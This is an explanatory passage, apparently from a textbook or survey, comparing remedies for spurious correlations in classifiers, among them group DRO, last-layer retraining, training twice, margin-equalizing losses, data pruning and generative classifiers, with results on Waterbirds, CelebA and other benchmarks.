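Adaptation is meant to improve average accuracy, but it can reduce accuracy on rare groups. With settings chosen for worst-group accuracy, adapting the CelebA model lowered its accuracy on blond men from 84.7% to 51.3%. Blond men are rare in the test data too, so a model that takes this into account will more often classify a man as not blond. This raises average accuracy but misclassifies more blond men.

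The method also needs a record of the spurious feature in training. Sun and colleagues filled in missing records with a model's guesses and report that accuracy barely dropped, which is true of average accuracy on three of the datasets. On CivilComments, however, with about 94% of the records missing, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.4% and worst-group accuracy from 79.3% to 66.6%.

### Which policy suits which situation

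| Policy | Better when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use all features as they are | The feature's relation to the label is about as stable as that of the core features, or can change only a little | A large change or a reversal |
| Ignore the feature | Its relation may change by an unknown amount, there is no deployment data to learn from, and errors in the worst environment or group matter most | Lower accuracy wherever the relation still holds, especially with few training data |
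| Keep the feature and re-estimate its relation | The relation changes, unlabelled deployment data are available, and each group still looks the same | A wrong correction if the groups look different, and losses for rare groups |

There can be reasons other than accuracy to ignore a feature. An employer, for example, may have to ignore an applicant's sex even where using it would improve a prediction. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address objections of this kind.

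For the pneumonia detectors, re-estimation would work if the mix of patients changed at a hospital already in the training data. At a new hospital with different machines and markers, the spurious feature takes a value absent from the training data, so the method has no existing group to reweight. A model that ignores which hospital an image came from is safer there, if the developer can build one.

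The chest tubes from the previous section are a harder case because they would probably pass tests of stability. A model meant to find untreated patients should still ignore the tubes, even if that somewhat lowers its average accuracy.

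## Changing the training data, the last layer or the loss

A model trained in the ordinary way will keep relying on a spurious feature, so a developer who wants to prevent this has to change how the model learns. Some remedies reweight or discard training cases, one refits only the last layer of the network, and others replace the loss. They differ in what somebody has to know about the spurious feature beforehand, and papers sometimes understate how much that is.

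Results from different papers are hard to compare. In the main comparisons below, ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of between 32% and 75%, depending partly on whether the network was pretrained on other images. Each remedy is therefore best judged by its gain over ordinary training in the same paper.

### Training against the worst group

Suppose every training case comes with a group label, such as "waterbird on land". *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

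$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta),$$

where L_g is the average loss over the training cases in group g. The model never receives the group labels as an input, so it doesn't need them in deployment.

Sagawa and colleagues solve this by keeping a weight q_g for each group. Each training example, with group g and loss ℓ, leads to two updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q \ell}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell .$$

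The two η's are step sizes, and between the updates the algorithm rescales the group weights to add up to 1. Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25 each and η_q is 0.1. If the loss stays at 0.1 in the two aligned groups and at 2 in the two conflicting ones, then after ten examples from each group the conflicting groups together have 87% of the weight. Once their loss falls to the level of the others, their share of the weight stops growing.

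Group DRO did little for networks that fitted nearly every training case. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either ordinary training or group DRO, because the training loss was close to zero in every group, so group DRO had no high-loss group to improve. (On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points, although the paper's text reports no improvement.) A much stronger penalty on large weights keeps the network from fitting every case, and with it group DRO reached 86.7% on CelebA. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8%, because a network that can't fit every case fails on the rare ones first.

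Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. In the Waterbirds dataset, C = 2 adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on this dataset from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

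The table gives their results after a wider search for good settings. Upweighting means drawing training examples from all groups equally often. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% / 97.0% | 88.0% / 95.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% / 94.9% | 83.3% / 92.9% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
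| MultiNLI | 66.4% / 82.8% | 64.8% / 81.2% | 77.7% / 81.4% |

Upweighting fixes the group weights in advance, whereas group DRO adjusts them to the losses. This difference can matter because some groups are easier to fit than their size suggests. For neural networks, there may be no fixed weights that give the group DRO solution. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.6 in both of two groups, a second has losses of 0 and 1, and a third has losses of 1 and 0. The first model has the lowest worst-group loss. But either the second or the third has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5 for any choice of weights, so training with fixed weights never picks the first.

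### When the groups miss the real cue

Group DRO can change only how much each group counts, and that may not be enough to break the correlation. Zhou and colleagues show why with a small example, which translates into cows and camels. Somebody has divided the photographs by collection instead of by background:

| | Collection 1 | Collection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On grass | all cows | half cows, half camels |
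| On sand | half cows, half camels | all camels |

In each collection, half the pictures show grass. If collection 1 gets a weight of q and collection 2 gets 1 − q, the share of cows is (1 + q)/2 among pictures with grass and q/2 among pictures with sand. The difference is always one half, so grass predicts "cow" equally well under every weighting. Giving more weight to the camels on grass also gives more weight to the camels on sand, because they belong to the same collection.

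Zhou and colleagues deliberately built such a division of CelebA. One group contained all the blond women. The other contained all the blond men, but its women were all dark-haired, so giving it extra weight would teach the model that men can be blond but women can't. In the worst of the true groups, group DRO scored 86.1% when trained on the true groups and 42.9% when trained on the mixed ones, compared with 40.1% for ordinary training.

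The failure also occurred with a more natural way of dividing the data into groups. In a collection of tweets with four labels, including "hateful" and "normal", dialect was the spurious feature. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 34.3% to 56.0% when there was a group for every combination of dialect and label, but only to 35.2% when the groups were based on dialect alone. Sagawa and colleagues report from supplementary experiments that group DRO can tolerate imperfect groups, so the damage must depend on how the grouping errors are distributed. Putting the aligned and conflicting cases of one label into the same group seems especially harmful.

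Zhou and colleagues fix the method by also giving extra weight to the highest-loss cases within each group. On the mixed CelebA groups, worst-group accuracy reached 82.9%, but average accuracy fell from 95.9% to 89.3%. However, they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which still required knowing the true groups.

### Discarding cases instead of reweighting them

When a network fits every training case, upweighting the conflicting cases leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged, as the section on training explained, but deleting aligned cases changes it. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues observed this difference, and Puli and colleagues extended the observation to tasks in which the core feature determines the label.

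If ten of 1,000 training cases conflict with the shortcut, a classifier can follow the shortcut and memorize those ten. Upweighting them doesn't change how many it has to memorize. If the developer instead deletes 980 aligned cases, ten of each kind remain. Any weight on the shortcut then lowers as many margins as it raises, and a classifier that followed the shortcut would have to memorize half the data.

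Cutting every group to the size of the smallest can leave a tiny training set. In the artificial data of Puli and colleagues, each input also contains 298 random values. With twenty training cases, a max-margin classifier can memorize all of them using smaller weights than it would need to rely on the core feature. By a rough calculation, it would then get about 60% of new cases right in both the aligned and conflicting groups. Puli and colleagues give the same warning in general terms. In Waterbirds, this method would leave 224 of 4,795 images, which may be enough for a pretrained network but hardly for one trained from scratch.

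### Refitting only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* proposed training a network in the ordinary way, freezing everything except the last layer, and fitting a new last layer on a small balanced set, in which all groups are equally common.

*Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) lists results for a version that takes its balanced set from the training data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rises from 74.8% with ordinary training to 90.2%, while average accuracy falls from 98.1% to 97.0%, a smaller drop than with the other remedies in the comparison.

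The last layer only weighs and adds up the features that earlier layers compute, as with animal and background in the section on errors, so refitting it cannot create a feature that recognizes birds. If the new layer classifies 90% of the worst group correctly, the frozen layers must already have contained most of the information about the bird, and the old last layer gave too much weight to the background.

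Without using group labels, Le (2025) reports a related finding in *Out of Spuriousity* that a fully trained network contains a smaller one that uses only the core features. This evidence is somewhat weaker, because choosing which connections to keep is itself a form of training and can produce behaviour that the full network never had.

Part of the information about birds may also come from earlier training. Sagawa and colleagues started their Waterbirds experiments from a network pretrained on other data. Last-layer retraining on such a network doesn't show that 4,795 images with matching backgrounds would have taught it the shape of a bird. Last-layer retraining also helps less on MultiNLI, where it raises worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 71.5% in Mulchandani and Kim's table, while group DRO, which adjusts every layer, reaches 77.7%. The frozen layers of a language model may separate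 meaning from negation words less cleanly than those of an image model separate birds from backgrounds.

### Training again on the first model's errors

*Just Train Twice* uses no group labels in training. A first network trains briefly, so that it learns the easy cue but not the exceptions. The cases it gets wrong should be mostly those where the cue conflicts with the label. A second network trains on all the data, with those cases counted several times. Mulchandani and Kim list its worst-group accuracy as 86.7% on Waterbirds, where the average is 93.3%, and 72.6% on MultiNLI, where the average is 78.6%.

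Researchers must choose how long to train the first network and how heavily to weight its errors. If the network trains for too long, it memorizes the exceptions and leaves no errors to weight. If it stops too early, its errors include many cases that are difficult but aren't exceptions. Average accuracy on validation data is a poor guide to these choices, because a network can score well by using the shortcut. Researchers have therefore usually picked the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on that data, which requires group labels.

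Puli and colleagues chose all settings without group labels, using average accuracy with each class counted equally. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of training twice fell from 75.2% to 53.3%, below the 57.5% of ordinary training. On CivilComments it fell from 69.9% to 53.4%, again below ordinary training. On Waterbirds it stayed at 71.7%. The method's training step needs no group labels, but the results that made it well known relied on them to choose settings.

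Ordinary training, the baseline, also benefits from hidden labels. On CelebA, it scored 72.8% when the researchers chose its step size, weight decay and stopping point by worst-group accuracy, and 57.5% when they did not.

### Losses that even out the margins

Puli and colleagues base their remedy on their explanation of the problem. In their artificial data, a classifier that uses only the core feature gives every case the same margin, while one that relies on the shortcut gives large margins to cases where the shortcut agrees with the label and small margins to cases where it conflicts. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this difference, because its loss keeps falling as long as all the margins grow.

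They prove that equal margins rule out the shortcut in these data when there are more cases than features. If every training case has a margin of exactly b, the weights must satisfy one equation per case. A weight of b on the core feature and zero on everything else solves them all. This is the only solution because there are more equations than unknowns and the inputs contain random values.

A loss can encourage equal margins by penalizing large ones. The simplest of the four versions they test adds the squared score to the usual log-loss. Since the label is +1 or −1, the squared score equals the squared margin m², and the loss for one case is

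$$\ln(1+e^{-m})+\lambda m^2 .$$

With λ = 0.1, this is lowest at a margin of about 1.18, where it equals 0.41. At a margin of 5 it is 2.51. If the model relies on the background, aligned cases overshoot the best margin and conflicting cases fall short of it, and reducing the weight on the background corrects both. (Another version multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. For that loss the paper gives the best margin as 0.278 times a constant T, but that is the value after the shrinking; the margin itself is 1.278T.)

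The table gives worst-group accuracy, first with settings chosen by means of group labels and then without.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% → 57.5% | 70.8% → 69.1% | 60.1% → 60.7% |
| Training twice | 75.2% → 53.3% | 71.7% → 71.7% | 69.9% → 53.4% |
| Penalty on the squared score | 81.4% → 70.3% | 80.5% → 78.7% | 69.9% → 67.8% |

Without group labels, all four versions beat both ordinary training and training twice on all three datasets, and they need only one round of training. However, the figures are averages of just two runs. The squared penalty depends on group labels less than training twice does, but it still lost 11 points on CelebA without them.

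The argument for equal margins assumes that the core feature determines the label. In Coloured MNIST a quarter of the labels are wrong, and a model can give the mislabelled cases the same positive margin as the rest only by using colour or memorizing them. The proof also requires more cases than features. A large network can reach equal margins in many ways, some of which use the shortcut, so the theorem does not fully explain the good results on real images.

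### Removing a few harmful training cases

Mulchandani and Kim asked which training examples containing a spurious feature teach a network to rely on it. They drew a line through the middle of each of 100 training images from one CIFAR-10 class, which is 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set. They then drew the same line on every test image of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first.

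When the 100 images were the ones an ordinarily trained network had found easiest, the line caused the new network to misclassify almost none of the test images. The network responded to the line early in training but later stopped. When the 100 images were the hardest, the network misclassified almost all the test images with the line. This fits Nagarajan and colleagues' account of geometric skew, in which a classifier needs the shortcut mainly for aligned cases whose core feature is weak. An easy picture of a ship, by contrast, gets a large margin without the line.

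One possible fix is to delete the few training examples that combine the spurious feature with a core feature that is hard to learn. In an experiment on CelebA with gender as the label, 10% of the men in the training set wore glasses and none of the women did. A network trained normally often misclassified women with glasses as men. Deleting the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly reduced these errors, but deleting the easiest 97% of them did not help.

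A developer who doesn't know which people wear glasses can delete the hardest pictures of each class, whatever they contain. This worked on CelebA and on a set of photographs in which networks confuse dog sleds with skis because both appear on snow. It works because the cue is weak in these datasets. Pictures with the cue are about as common among the hard pictures as among the easy ones, so the deleted pictures include the harmful ones.

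The same procedure would do harm if the cue were strong. In Waterbirds the background makes aligned pictures easy, so the hardest pictures are mostly birds on the wrong background, which are the ones a network needs. Mulchandani and Kim therefore use group labels there and delete hard cases only from the aligned groups. They say their technique doesn't require knowing which cases contain the feature, but that is true only for weak cues. A developer who knows nothing about the cue can't tell which of the two procedures is safe.

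With group labels, pruning reaches a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 75.9% on MultiNLI, with average accuracies of 92.5% and 81.1%. Mulchandani and Kim call this state of the art, but in their table group DRO does better in the worst group on MultiNLI, at 77.7%. On Waterbirds, pruning's lead over last-layer retraining is within the margin of error. They also list group DRO at 86.0% on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues obtained 91.4% after tuning. They leave out the stronger version of last-layer retraining because it uses a separate balanced set. It is fairer to say that several methods with full group labels reach about 90% on Waterbirds.

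Pruning also has to happen before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks trained for 70 passes through data with a spurious pattern, then for another 70 without the examples that contained it. They relied on the pattern about as much afterwards as before. When the goal is instead to shrink the dataset, existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers, as Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe found in *DROP* (2025).

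### Modelling the input instead of the label

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the picture. A *generative classifier* learns the reverse, the probability of the picture given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\;p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, build generative classifiers from the kinds of models used to generate images and text. For images, they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a bird, they add noise to the photograph, have the model remove it once given the label "waterbird" and once given "landbird", and choose the label that gives the smaller error. For text, they put a marker for the label in front of a comment and choose the label that makes the words most probable.

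The method should help because an ordinary classifier can stop learning too early. Once it can classify the aligned pictures correctly from the background, they contribute almost nothing to further training. A generative model has to account for the whole picture, so it must learn the bird as well. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues found that the training signal from aligned comments soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but stayed strong throughout training in the generative one. Training an ordinary classifier to predict the text as an extra task did not help. It scored 35.4% in the worst group, compared with 35.7% without the extra task and 61.4% for the generative classifier. Evidently, learning about the text was not enough unless the label was part of the prediction.

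Every network was trained from scratch, and no group labels were used to choose settings. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on data like the training data. The second is accuracy in the worst group for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. For Camelyon (tissue slides), it is accuracy at a new hospital, and for FMoW (satellite images), it is accuracy in the worst region at a later time.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Generative classifier |
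|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% / 53.3% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The second figure improves on all five benchmarks, but accuracy on ordinary CivilComments data falls by 11 points. On CelebA, just balancing the classes takes far less compute and scores 68.9% in the worst group, half a point less, and 94.1% on ordinary data.

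The Waterbirds result also depends on an encoder, trained on other images, that compresses each image before it is passed to the diffusion model. With a simple encoder fitted to Waterbirds alone, worst-group accuracy was 61.7%, still almost twice the figure for ordinary training. On Camelyon, the simple encoder did better than the original one. The diffusion model has about fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest network it was compared with, but larger ordinary networks did not match its performance.

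A generative classifier still uses the background. If 95% of the birds in each class stand on the matching background, then under a perfect model of the pictures an unusual background would divide the odds of the right answer by 19. Clear details of the bird could easily outweigh that, but blurred ones may not. In the earlier example where the animal's shape was right 85% of the time and the background 95%, a perfect generative classifier would follow the background, just as the Bayes-optimal predictor does. The remedy therefore corrects a failure of training, but it can't make up for a core feature that is less informative than the spurious one. Li and colleagues found the same in a simulation. Their generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature when the core feature was precise, but it did worse than ordinary training on both kinds of data when they made the core feature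 four times as noisy.

The diffusion-based classifier is also slow. In the two-class experiments, classifying each photograph took 200 runs of the diffusion model, and Li and colleagues say that diffusion-based classifiers currently need too much computation to be practical.

### When nobody has listed the cue

Suppose the developers of a bird classifier have recorded every background, but most of the waterbird pictures also carry a photographer's signature that nobody has noticed. Group DRO with the four usual groups would then encourage the model to use the signature, because it predicts the right label for most pictures in all four groups and so lowers the loss even in the worst group. Last-layer retraining on a set that balances the backgrounds would not fix this, because the signature would still predict the label in that set.

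Training twice needs no list, but it responds only to cues that make the first network fail. If that network relies mostly on the background, its errors are mostly birds on the wrong background, and most of the waterbirds among them still have the signature. Mulchandani and Kim found that errors are also uninformative when a cue is weak. In their test with glasses, the first network's errors could not be used to identify who wore glasses, even when half the men did.

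Clustering the data is another way to get groups without a list. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tweets into eight clusters by meaning and used these as groups. Group DRO then scored between 32.8% and 34.5% in the worst of the true groups, compared with 34.3% for ordinary training. Their own version reached 45.1%, but its average accuracy was 70.7% instead of 79.7%. They again used the true groups to choose settings.

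Losses that even out margins respond to any cue that makes margins unequal, even one nobody has named. A generative classifier gives an unnoticed cue roughly the influence its frequency in training warrants. Camelyon is the closest thing to a real test with unnoticed cues, because hospitals differ in many details of staining and sample collection that no group label records. At the new hospital, the generative classifier scored 90.8% and ordinary training scored 78.3%. Training twice scored 65.8%, and the method of Nam and colleagues, which also concentrates on cases that a deliberately biased network gets wrong, scored 66.3%. Li and colleagues did not test the margin losses.

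All of these remedies need some training cases where the cue and the core feature disagree. If every waterbird picture had the signature and no landbird picture did, there would be no group of conflicting cases to upweight and no error to learn from. A classifier that used only the signature would give every case the same margin, and a generative model would treat the signature as conclusive. The developer would have to find a waterbird picture without a signature, or remove the signature from one.
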